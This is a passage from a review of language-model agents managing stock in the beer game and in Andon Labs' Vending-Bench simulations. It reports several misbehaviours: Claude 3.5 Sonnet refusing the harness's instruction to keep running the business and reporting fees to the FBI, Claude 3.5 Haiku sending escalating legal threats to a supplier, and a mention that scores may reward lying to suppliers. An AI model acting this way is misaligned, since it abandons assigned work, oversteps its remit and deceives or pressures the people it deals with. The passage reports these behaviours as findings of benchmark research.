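Extra stock greatly reduced the median team cost, to $1,890, even though keeping 12 cases at every stage for 48 weeks would itself cost $1,152. Croson and colleagues call such a reserve "coordination stock" because it protects against partners' decisions rather than changes in customer demand. They acknowledge that it would also help if players were worried about something else, so its success does not prove that distrust caused the swings.

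### Hoarding

Sterman's rule leaves out the possibility that people want more stock because goods are scarce. Sterman and Dogan (2015) examine this reaction in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, using the version of the game with constant demand. They distinguish hoarding (building up a larger safety stock) from phantom ordering (ordering more than is needed to meet demand).

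Phantom ordering can be rational when buyers compete for limited goods. Suppose two shops each need 80 cases from a supplier that has only 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 instead, it gets about 67. In the beer game, each supplier has only one customer and the factory can brew any amount, so a buyer gains nothing by inflating an order. The extra units only lengthen the supplier's backlog, which makes the shortage look worse and can prompt another inflated order.

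Even so, Bloomberg's *How the 'Beer Game' Helps Retailers Solve Toilet Paper Crisis* (2020) reports that 22% of participants ordered more than 25 times what they needed. With demand of 4 cases, that means ordering more than 100 in one week, which is far too many to be a sensible precaution and would cost over $50 a week to store.

### Training, talking and sharing information

If players distrust one another, letting them talk should help. Wu and Katok (2005), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, tested this with 48 teams who knew that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week. Some players first practised one role for 20 weeks, some practised running all four stages themselves, and some had no practice. Half the teams then had ten minutes to plan together, while players in the other half spent the time thinking alone.

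Neither practice nor talking alone removed the bullwhip effect, but orders became much steadier when players had run the whole chain and could then plan as a team. Three of the seven teams in this group came close to a plan in which the retailer holds all the stock and everyone orders 4 cases a week. The other stages then have no reserve, so they must trust the retailer not to react to each week's sales. One player in the group suggested another sound strategy, passing on each incoming order unchanged, but their teammates rejected it.

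Each player's screen also showed the total goods that player had on order, which players in earlier experiments had to work out themselves. The bullwhip effect appeared anyway, so difficulty in adding up past orders is probably not its main cause.

Sharing stock levels mostly helps the stages furthest from the customer. When Croson and Donohue let players see everyone's stock, orders became substantially steadier upstream but changed little downstream. Players still neglected orders they had placed but not yet received, so Croson and Donohue suggest that upstream players used the information to anticipate and prepare for large orders.

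Sharing customer demand data can help in the classic game, where a factory that receives an order for 30 cases cannot tell that customers are buying 8. Wu and Katok cite two earlier experiments in which sharing this data improved performance. It is not sufficient, though, because Croson and colleagues' players still performed poorly when they could all see that customers bought 4 cases a week.

### Chains of stronger and weaker models

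Jiang and colleagues' experiment measuring attention to the supply line is also the most detailed on how language models affect one another in the beer game. They classed the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, as stronger, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 as weaker. For each developer, they tested six four-agent teams. One had only weaker agents, one had only stronger agents, and the other four each had one stronger agent and three weaker ones, with the stronger agent at a different stage in each team. They ran each team 32 times with shared information and 32 times without it, for a total of 768 games.

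Agents saw only their own situation unless information was shared, in which case the prompt gave the stock and backlog of all four stages. The main measure was the variance of each agent's orders. The variance of customer demand is about 7. The human comparison data came from students in *A replication study of operations management experiments in Management Science* (Davis, Flicker, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023), which repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment at two universities.

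| Team | Median order variance, no sharing | Median order variance, sharing | Team cost, no sharing | Team cost, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | $751 | $585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | $487 | $407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | $642 | $586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | $567 | $412 |
| Students, Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 | – | – |
| Students, Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 | – | – |

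The weaker models' medians are close to the students', but their averages are much lower. Without sharing, the students' average variances were 8,434 and 1,148 because a few people placed very large orders, while no model team averaged more than 59. The models resembled a typical player and showed little of the extreme ordering that is so damaging in human teams. The models' games also lasted only 20 weeks, and Sterman's players reached their largest backlogs between weeks 20 and 25, so longer games might have produced larger swings.

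The bullwhip effect appeared in every kind of team. Jiang and colleagues reported that variance increased by 74% to 82% in teams of identical models. These figures may instead be the share of steps up the chain at which variance rose, since 79 of the 96 steps in a condition is 82.3%. If so, they would be close to the 82% that Croson and Donohue found among people.

When agents did not share information, adding a stronger wholesaler, distributor or factory to a weaker team lowered that agent's own costs but raised the cost of the whole chain above that of four weaker agents. A stronger retailer brought moderate gains. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher costs to neglect of the supply line together with self-interest. The agents may simply have acted in their own interest because they were told to. Jiang and colleagues defined success as each agent's own cost, and their prompt included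 "Your aim is to minimize the cost" without mentioning the team. Croson and Donohue, by contrast, paid people according to their whole team's costs.

Sharing information reduced order variance and total cost for all four teams of identical models. However, the prompt with shared information also told agents to use it to make "globally optimal decisions", which gave them a different goal as well as more information. Jiang and colleagues conclude that transparency aligned the agents' interests, but the new instruction alone could have done this. Testing the stock figures and the new goal separately would show which was responsible. In contrast to these gains, Long and colleagues report that extra data made some stronger models do worse.

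The same group tested more limited sharing in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), with DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B. Sharing between just two neighbouring stages helped about as much as sharing across the whole chain. Replacing two agents in a Llama chain with stronger models that shared information made orders about as steady as in an all-Qwen chain. Stronger agents therefore don't always destabilise a weaker chain, but the better result here could be due to using two of them, letting them share information or starting from a much weaker model.

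### Telling a model to be cautious

Some researchers use the prompt to give agents an attitude to risk, then measure how their orders change. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a language model that could look up supply chain training materials and had it play 24 weeks of the beer game. Agents given the "risk-averse" prompt were told to avoid running out "at all costs" and to place larger orders earlier. Those given the "risk-neutral" prompt were told to balance the two costs, and those given the "risk appetite" prompt were told to seek the highest reward and keep stock low. The table shows the variance of orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand.

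| Prompt | Retailer, no sharing | Factory, no sharing | Retailer, sharing | Factory, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 6.1 | 54,216 | 4.8 | 378 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.9 | 109 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Risk appetite | 1.5 | 246 | 2.4 | 112 |

A ratio of 54,216 implies that the factory's weekly orders had a standard deviation of roughly 600 cases, while customers bought an average of 4. Caution alone does not explain this. In week 7 of one risk-averse game, the wholesaler owed the retailer 36 cases and was itself waiting for 160 from the distributor. It ordered 60 more, the 36 it owed plus two weeks of orders at 12, without subtracting the 160. In this version no stage could handle more than 20 cases a week, so larger orders could not bring the goods any sooner. The prompt created the first excess, and the agents then multiplied it by ignoring what they had already ordered.

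*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, a 2025 study of the same kind, also included agents with no instruction about risk. Risk-averse agents built up stock. The uninstructed, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents did not differ significantly in how much they focused on their own profit. *Testing the impact of risk attitude on the Bullwhip effect* found that risk-averse teams of people also produced a larger bullwhip effect than risk-seeking teams.

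The match with people is weak evidence about the models' own attitude to risk, because an agent that orders more after reading that it should "place larger orders earlier" is following an instruction. The instruction is also narrower than risk aversion, which normally means accepting a worse average result for less variation. A risk-averse player would worry about having too much unsold beer as well as running out.

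To count as a disposition, a behavior would have to appear without being requested, survive rewording of the prompt and carry over to other tasks. The uninstructed agents are therefore the most informative group. Newer models' behavior may not survive rewording, since their preferences between gambles depended on how the question was worded. The prompted experiments are more useful for showing how easily a few sentences can change the behavior of a whole supply chain. When the agents did not share information, the factory's order variance was about 500 times as large under the risk-averse prompt as under the risk-neutral one.

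### Testing models and replacing human subjects

Researchers use these experiments both to find out how well models manage stock and to predict how people would behave. For the first purpose, an experiment needs a clearly stated goal, enough information to pursue it and a known best answer, but the model's mistakes don't need to resemble human ones. Jiang and colleagues' experiment falls short as such a test mainly because its prompt doesn't make clear whose cost counts and omits the distribution of demand.

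Models that substitute for people should make the same errors for the same reasons, vary as much as people do, and respond to changes in the game as people would. Jiang and colleagues regard their models' steadier orders and clearer response to information sharing as an advantage because small effects are easier to detect, but this is a drawback for predicting people. Sharing significantly reduced the median order variance in all four teams of identical models, but among the students the effect was clear only at Wisconsin–Madison. A researcher who relied on the models would have overestimated the effect of sharing at Dallas.

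Reproducing the bullwhip effect is also too easy a test of whether an agent thinks like a person. Jiang and colleagues trained two conventional programs on the game by trial and error, and both amplified orders and gave too little weight to the supply line, though neither is a plausible model of human thought.

Croson and colleagues' four versions of the experiment would be a harder test. People ordered the wrong amount at the start about equally often whether or not they had reason to distrust their partners, but their later orders were much steadier when they knew the best rule or had spare stock. A model would have to reproduce both results to be a good substitute for people. The experiment would also show whether a model orders extra as a precaution, because such a model should stop when told that its partners are programs following the best rule.

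## Differences between repeated runs of the same model

When the same model plays the beer game twice with the same prompt and customer demand, one game can cost several times as much as the other. A firm that uses an agent to place its orders gets one of these outcomes, not their average. Long and colleagues studied these differences by running each version of the game 30 times and comparing the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

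Repeated runs start to differ because the model chooses words with some randomness, which a temperature of zero reduces but does not remove. In *MemCode* (2026), GPT-4o mini took a test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, and the number of correct answers varied by 13. Such small differences hardly matter when the questions are separate, but in the beer game, a different order in week 6 changes the stock and backlog the model sees in every later week.

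### Costs over 30 runs

The table shows total costs in 25-week games in which customers buy 4 cases a week and then 8. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Player | Average cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | about $1,770 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | about $2,090 | 52% | $8,912 |
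| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | about $410 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Six student teams | $6,239 | about $5,600 | 90% | $14,755 |

Qwen-3 4B, an Alibaba model with only 4 billion parameters, did far better than the other two. Even its worst game cost less than their average game. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones perform better.

Long and colleagues report an average cost of $6,739 for the students, but the six costs they list average $6,239. They left out a seventh team, whose total cost rose from $6,258.50 by week 20 to $79,878.50 by week 25.

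### How strong the student benchmark is

The claim that models cut costs by up to 80% comes from 20-week games. With its best set-up, Qwen had an average cost of $652, compared with $3,207 for the students. More than 100 students took part, but they played in teams, so their average comes from only eleven results. Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team that spent $208,920, which lowered the students' average cost.

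Four of the eleven remaining student teams account for about three quarters of the total cost, and the median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 over 20 weeks, a third less than the students' average, but seven of the teams spent less. The standard error of the students' average is about $900, so GPT-5 mini's advantage of $1,065 could be due to chance. Qwen's advantage is too large to be due to chance, and its cost of $652 is lower than even the best student team's $695.50.

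A small company experiment reached the opposite conclusion. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans* (Happily Labs, 2026) compared four teams of a small, fast model with two human teams, some of whose members had played before. The experiment charged twice the usual rates. At the usual rates, costs over 32 weeks would have averaged about $2,350 for the model teams and $910 for the human teams. Six games are weak evidence about models, but they show how much the result depends on which people are in the comparison, since these two human teams spent far less in 32 weeks than the average Georgia Tech team spent in 20.

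The length of the game matters too, because costs are still climbing at week 20. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $107 a week in the 20-week games, and the 25-week average implies about $357 a week for weeks 21 to 25.

### Budget caps, shared demand and a reworded goal

Long and colleagues tried several ways to improve the agents' play without retraining them. A budget cap stopped an agent from placing orders it could not pay for. A coordinating program showed all four agents what customers had bought that week. A reworded prompt changed the goal from minimizing total costs to minimizing "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". The table shows average costs over 20 weeks.

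| Model | No change | Budget cap | Demand shared | Goal reworded | Cap and shared demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | $4,383 | $3,956 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | $1,765 | $2,620 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | $1,559 | $1,758 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $708 | $678 | $1,236 | $652 |

The cap and the shared demand figure helped every model, though Qwen had little to gain. Rewording the goal helped GPT-4o mini a great deal. In Long and colleagues' figures, it also raised Qwen's cost by 70% and GPT-5 mini's by 22%, and lowered Llama's by 15%, although they describe its effect on more advanced models as negligible. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Llama could be partly chance, but Qwen's is much too large for that. If the weights are the two cost rates, the new wording describes nearly the same goal as the old one, so it should not have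 changed the orders of a model with a settled ordering rule.

Long and colleagues write that many earlier models incurred ten times the costs of human teams, but their figures don't support this. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest costs of the models they list, incurred 3.7 times the human costs, and GPT-4o mini incurred 2.2 times. They also list the same default cost, $7,093, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which looks like a copying error.

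More information did not always help. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost to $2,171. More advanced models did worse with this material than with the current week's demand alone, although Long and colleagues list no costs for them in that condition. They also report that telling agents their inventory position or the goods on order helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. In human experiments, by contrast, sharing stock levels steadied the stages furthest from the customer. The result is also evidence against adding the total on order to the prompt, the simplest remedy for agents that neglect the supply line.

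### Why a small model did best

The Qwen model that played the 20-week games was probably Qwen-3 4B, although Long and colleagues label those results "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct". The costs match the percentages they give elsewhere for Qwen-3 4B. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct is an older and smaller model that does not reason at length before answering, so if the label were right, it would undermine their conclusion that reasoning ability matters most.

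In either case, a model with a few billion parameters beat much larger ones, probably because restrained ordering works well in the classic game. Each stage could simply pass on the order it receives, which requires no forecast or memory. With the usual 12 cases at each stage and the traditional delays, the whole chain would then spend $528 over 25 weeks, a third of Qwen's average and about an eighth of GPT-5 mini's.

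A more sophisticated player can easily do worse than a simple one. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), an article for managers, reports that newer reasoning models often used the base-stock policy, which means ordering enough to bring stock up to a target. This policy amplifies swings in orders if the player keeps raising the target after large orders. A small model that mostly copies the incoming order would avoid this. The prompt ends with a sample answer of 5 cases, which may lead a model that is easily influenced by its prompt to place small orders.

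This is a guess about how Qwen played, and comparing the orders it placed with the orders it received would test it. Qwen's costs rose 70% after a change in the prompt's wording, which suggests that its success depended on the prompt. That success is therefore weak evidence that small models manage stock well in general.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues use the term agent bullwhip for a different kind of growth, in the differences between repeated runs. They take one week, such as week 15, and calculate the variance of a stage's order across all the runs. Dividing it by the same variance for the stage below gives

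agent bullwhip ratio = (variance across runs of this stage's order) / (variance across runs of the order from the stage below)

Suppose that in week 15 of three runs, the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variances are 0.67 and 10.67, so the ratio is 16. A ratio above 1 means the runs differ more at the higher stage. Agent bullwhip can also develop over time, when the variance across runs at one stage grows from week to week.

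In repeated runs of Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders were nearly the same each time, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences between runs also grew as the game went on. Costs varied in a roughly similar way across Happily Labs' four model teams. The standard deviation between teams was 140 for retailers, 387 for wholesalers and 456 for distributors, but only 266 for factories.

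The two kinds of bullwhip can occur separately. Four programs that follow the same bad rule would produce huge swings in every game, but the games would be identical, so there would be no agent bullwhip.

### Variation from customers and variation from the model

In practice, orders vary both because customers buy different amounts and because the model responds differently to the same situation. Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula:

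total variance = variance of the average order for each demand pattern + average variance within each demand pattern

The variance in orders has two parts, one due to demand and one due to the model. Suppose a quiet season and a busy season are equally likely. The factory orders either 6 or 10 cases in the quiet season and either 10 or 22 in the busy season, with both amounts equally likely in each season. The average orders for the two seasons are 8 and 16, and the variance of these averages is 16, which is the part due to demand. The variance within the quiet season is 4 and within the busy season 36. These average 20, which is the part due to the model, so the total variance is 36. Better information about customers could reduce the part due to demand but would not directly reduce the part due to the model.

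Customer demand was the same in all 30 runs, so all the variation between runs came from the model. The experiment cannot show how large this variation would be compared with the effect of ordinary changes in demand.

Long and colleagues explain why the model's part grows along the chain by letting each stage's target vary at random from week to week in their simplified chain of base-stock policies. A target that is one case too high adds a case to this week's order and removes one from next week's, so the variance of the retailer's orders is twice the variance of its target. Each higher stage's orders include the variation from below plus the variation that its own target adds.

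The variation grows more when each stage revises its forecast more readily. Suppose the wobble has a standard deviation of one case at every stage. If no stage revises its forecast, the standard deviation of orders rises from 1.4 cases at the retailer to 2.8 at the factory. If each stage moves its forecast a fifth of the way toward the latest order and aims for four weeks of stock, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to at least 10.2. This second chain multiplies each variance by about 3.3 at every step, just as it would the variance of random customer demand.

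The simplified chain explains the growth in variation over time less well. In this chain, variation rises from its starting value and then levels off, and for the retailer it stops growing after the second week. If differences between real runs keep widening for many weeks, shortages or an unstable ordering rule must be contributing.

### Why majority votes did not help

People often make a language model more dependable by asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer. This works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. Long and colleagues tried setting each order by a vote over 10 answers, a vote over 100, and the median answer. Runs still differed widely, and some games were very expensive.

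Choosing the most common of several answers cannot correct a mistake that the model usually makes. Suppose a retailer has an empty shelf and 20 cases on the way. In 70% of its answers, the model ignores the supply line and orders 16 cases, and in 30% it orders the correct 8. The most common of ten answers is then wrong about 90% of the time, and the most common of 100 is almost always wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this problem in small models answering hard science questions. Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, and found that two wrong answers were more likely to match when it was on.

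Consistent mistakes explain high costs but not why runs differ. All 30 runs start from the same position and face the same customers, so they would be identical if every vote came out the same way each time. Some votes must therefore be close. When 55% of answers favor ordering 8 cases and 45% favor 12, a vote over ten answers picks 8 in about 62% of runs, and a vote over 100 picks it in about 84%. The remaining runs order 12, which leaves them with different stock, so the model gets different questions from then on. A 25-week game involves 100 orders, so a few close votes are enough to separate the runs.

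The failure of the median is more surprising because the median of 100 scattered answers varies only about an eighth as much as a single answer. In the simplified chain, using the median would reduce the variation at every stage by the same factor and almost eliminate the agent bullwhip.

One possible reason that taking the median answer did not stop the runs from diverging is that the answers form two separate clusters. When the clusters are about equal in size, the median can easily jump from one to the other. Another is that the agents' ordering rule is unstable, like that of a retailer who orders enough to cover every shortage at once and ignores the goods already on the way. Small differences would then grow from week to week, and making them eight times smaller at the start would only delay the divergence. Long and colleagues favor this second kind of explanation, attributing the instability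 to agents overreacting to backlogs and neglecting the supply line, though they do not measure either tendency with a fitted ordering rule.

### Training and order limits

Averaging the model's answers did not help, so Long and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning. In each round of training, Qwen-3 4B played several games under the same conditions. A program scored each order by the costs that followed and compared it with orders placed by the same stage in the same week of the other games. Training then made the better orders more likely and the worse ones less likely, while a penalty kept the model from moving too far from its original behavior. Customer demand during training varied randomly around an average that changed from game to game, so the model was not trained on the classic jump in demand from 4 to 8.

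On the classic game, training cut the average cost over 30 runs from $1,585 to $952 and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%. The cost of the most expensive run fell from $2,847 to $1,353, which is less than the untrained model's average and less than the best student team's cost over the same 25 weeks. After training, no stage ordered 100 cases or more in a week. The trained model's average is still well above the $528 that simply passing orders on would cost under the usual starting conditions.

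Long and colleagues conclude that the instability came from a lack of specialised training, not from the randomness of language models. The lower average shows that the ordering rule improved, but reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied, which alone would bring the runs closer together. Giving both versions the same week's situation a hundred times would show how much each effect contributed to the improvement.

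They credit the success to feedback on the whole chain's costs. In the main experiment, all four stages trained one shared model, with a reward based on those costs. When each stage instead trained a separate model on its own costs, the differences between runs shrank only slightly and extreme orders persisted. But this version changed both the reward and whether the stages shared a model, so we can't tell which change mattered more. A shared model also learns from four times as much play, including the situations faced by the stages its orders affect. Independent companies could find it as hard to share a model as to share costs.

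Training improved reliability more clearly than profit in a different business simulation. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trained Qwen3.8-27B to buy for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. In a business the model had not seen before, the share of runs that lost over $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but this gain is uncertain because its standard error was $1,133.

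A budget cap needs no training and works on models that a firm cannot modify. It stops an agent from placing a huge order, so the next stage cannot overreact to it. In the 20-week games, the cap reduced Llama 4 Maverick's coefficient of variation from 46% to 37%. This understates the benefit because the average also fell; the standard deviation dropped by more than half, from $956 to $454. But the agent does not learn from the cap how much to order, and whoever sets it needs a fair idea of what demand could be. If sales tripled, a tight cap would block the orders needed to keep up.

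### Which differences matter to a user

The student teams' costs varied about twice as much as GPT-5 mini's, relative to their averages, but the students' spread mostly reflects differences between teams, including differences in skill, while the model's comes from one player repeating the same game. A firm can find a capable planner and keep that person, but a low-cost run by a model does not lower the cost of the next run.

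The coefficient of variation can also mislead a buyer comparing models. Over 20 weeks, it was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 42% for GPT-5 mini, but their standard deviations were almost equal, at $891 and $906. GPT-4o mini looks steadier only because its average cost was more than three times as high. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency and capability as separate qualities for this reason. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score on their measure of consistent outcomes. They tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

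Some variation between runs is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently, and these differences had no clear effect on success. In the beer game, however, the agent decides only how much to order, so a difference in that quantity can be expensive. Two runs with different orders may still cost the agent's owner the same, but the difference may matter to the supplier, who has to staff a factory for those orders.

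Variation between runs matters less to a firm with many supply chains. If a firm ran GPT-5 mini in 100 separate chains and the random differences were independent, the coefficient of variation of its total cost would be about 4.5%, compared with 45% for a single chain. The firm could budget fairly accurately, but it would still pay an average of $3,927 per chain, because any mistakes the model makes in every chain would not average out. A firm with a single chain might not survive an $8,644 run, so the worst cases matter as much to it as the average.

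## Running a shop for months, in simulation and in reality

Each player in the beer game has one supplier and decides only how much to order. A shopkeeper also has to find suppliers, agree on prices, choose products, remember what is on order, move goods from the storeroom to the shelf and collect the money. A current language model can do each of these jobs easily, but doing all of them for months is hard because a careless note or a misread email may not cause trouble until much later.

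In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 a day. If a delivery takes three days, the agent handles 25 to 50 messages between placing the order and receiving the goods. In the beer game, a player makes only three or four decisions between an order and its delivery.

### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench*, by the founders of the AI-testing company Andon Labs (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it $2 a day. The agent searched the web for wholesalers and emailed them. GPT-4o wrote the replies, using facts about the real companies. Goods reached a storeroom a few days after an order. To fill the machine, set prices or collect cash, the agent had to instruct a second program that stood in for a human helper. Sales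 depended on price, variety, weather, season and the day of the week.

At each step the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, though it could keep notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its purchase price. Most models had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, played for five hours through a chat window.

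| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

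These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are now dated. The human baseline was weak even then, because it comes from one person, whose game covered only 67 days and who was still making sales when it ended. That person gained about $5.10 a day, compared with about $4.70 per day of trading for o3-mini, so o3-mini's higher total came from trading for longer. Sonnet gained about $17 a day, so it led on daily gain as well as in total.

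The net worth figures also don't show whether an agent bought too much stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In Sonnet's best run by net worth, the agent ordered more stock based on what was left in the machine, although it already had some in the storeroom. The mistake did not lower its score, because net worth counted unsold stock at the price the agent had paid.

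### How one run collapsed

Sonnet's shortest run shows how a misread date could end a business that still had nearly all its money. The supplier confirmed the agent's order with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its helper to fill the machine, but deliveries could come later in the day. The goods had not arrived yet, so the helper reported an error. Waiting for the arrival notice would have solved the problem.

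The agent treated the error as a system failure. It also wrongly expected to fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and it then wrote to an executive team that didn't exist. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

The simulation had no way to close a business, so the daily fee continued. The agent thought the charges were theft and, at message 359, reported them to the FBI's internet crime centre. Whenever the agent replied without using a tool, the harness sent it the same reminder to continue its mission. At message 391 the agent refused because it considered the business dead. It never resumed trading, and the run ended at message 1,076. By the agent's count, it had lost $24 in fees and still had $476.

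Backlund and Petersson found that many of the failed runs first went wrong when the agent counted goods in transit as stock it could already use, the reverse of neglecting the supply line. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a different mistake in one run, when it checked the storeroom once, before the delivery, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent the supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

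The agents' responses to a brief delay then caused them to fail the task. o3-mini wrote out its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them in the required format, and could not act for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. The agents rarely recovered. In one run that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, so it filled the machine and made some sales.

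Part of the explanation may be that a model's earlier messages become evidence for its later ones. After twenty emails about a catastrophe, most of the recent history describes one. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon's founders, a host suggests that seeing the same failed attempt to quit thirty times would throw a model into chaos. Nobody has run the simple test of deleting the alarmed messages and letting the run continue.

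### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot fully explain why agents collapse. They tested whether agents collapse when their context window, the text they can take in at once, is full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day a model's 30,000-token history filled up and the day its sales stopped was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before.

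The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model stopped selling on day 25, but its history did not fill up until day 111. Its average and lowest results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81, and five of them stopped selling between 2 and 15 days after their history filled up.

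Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full history causes collapse. A model that sends few messages a day takes more days to fill its history and also gets through more days before it reaches the limit of 2,000 messages. Both figures could therefore rise together simply because the model sends fewer messages a day.

Backlund and Petersson got better evidence by changing the memory directly. They ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, and the agents with more memory did worse. There were only five runs of each and the results varied a lot, but if a shortage of memory caused the failures, the agents with more memory should have done better. The timing of Sonnet's worst run is also evidence against a memory shortage. The run lasted about 18 simulated days, while Sonnet's history took 51 days to fill on average, so the agent probably still had the supplier's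 email in memory when it misread the date.

### Vending-Bench 2

The second version keeps the single machine, the $500 and the $2 fee, but makes the business harder to run. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go bankrupt, and customers can demand refunds. But the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. Each run lasts a full year unless the agent goes bankrupt. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

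The instructions state that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so filling a storeroom no longer helps the score. Any can left over on the final day is worth nothing, which makes the last order of the year a newsvendor problem.

The old kind of collapse has largely disappeared. Andon's founders told Latent Space that models now routinely survive the full year. Scores have also risen quickly, and a line Andon Labs fitted through the successive record holders climbs by $822 a month. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it by mid-November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The table combines that report with Andon's figures.

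| Model | Average balance after one year | Profit or loss on the $500 start |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $15,984 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $15,015 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $13,928 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $10,682 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $10,037 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | $9,128 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,735 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | $4,922 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | −$465 |

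Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, so a newer model does not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that running a simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

No one has published a human result for this version. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores. The best model earns about a quarter of that. But $63,000 a year is a profit of about $170 a day from one machine, and the only person to play the original version earned about $5 a day, so the estimate is better read as a rough ceiling for skilled play than as what an ordinary person would earn.

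### What separates high scorers from low scorers

According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. By contrast, all of the original models used their tools much less after about day 120. The net worth of o3-mini fell during periods when it did little but advance to the next day.

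Steady work is now common enough that purchase prices probably explain more of the difference between leading models. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came twelfth. According to 新智元, its orders were too small to get the wholesale price, it bargained weakly, and it paid 40% more than others for the same goods. If a can sells for $2.50, paying $1.40 for it instead of $1.00 cuts the profit by 27%. Fable's profit for the year was 43% below Gemini's, so if those prices are typical, higher purchase prices could account for more than half of the gap.

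Small orders are reasonable when a supplier may disappear with the money, and an agent with $500 cannot afford to lose the payment for a large one. Fable seems to have been too cautious, partly because it suspected that the setbacks were tests. Andon Labs thinks Fable's reluctance to take risks is only part of the explanation, and 新智元 also mentions poor memory.

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 can bargain over the purchase price, unlike players in the classic games. A high score can therefore reflect skill at bargaining, or willingness to lie to suppliers, as well as skill at managing stock.

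### Twenty machines and one warehouse

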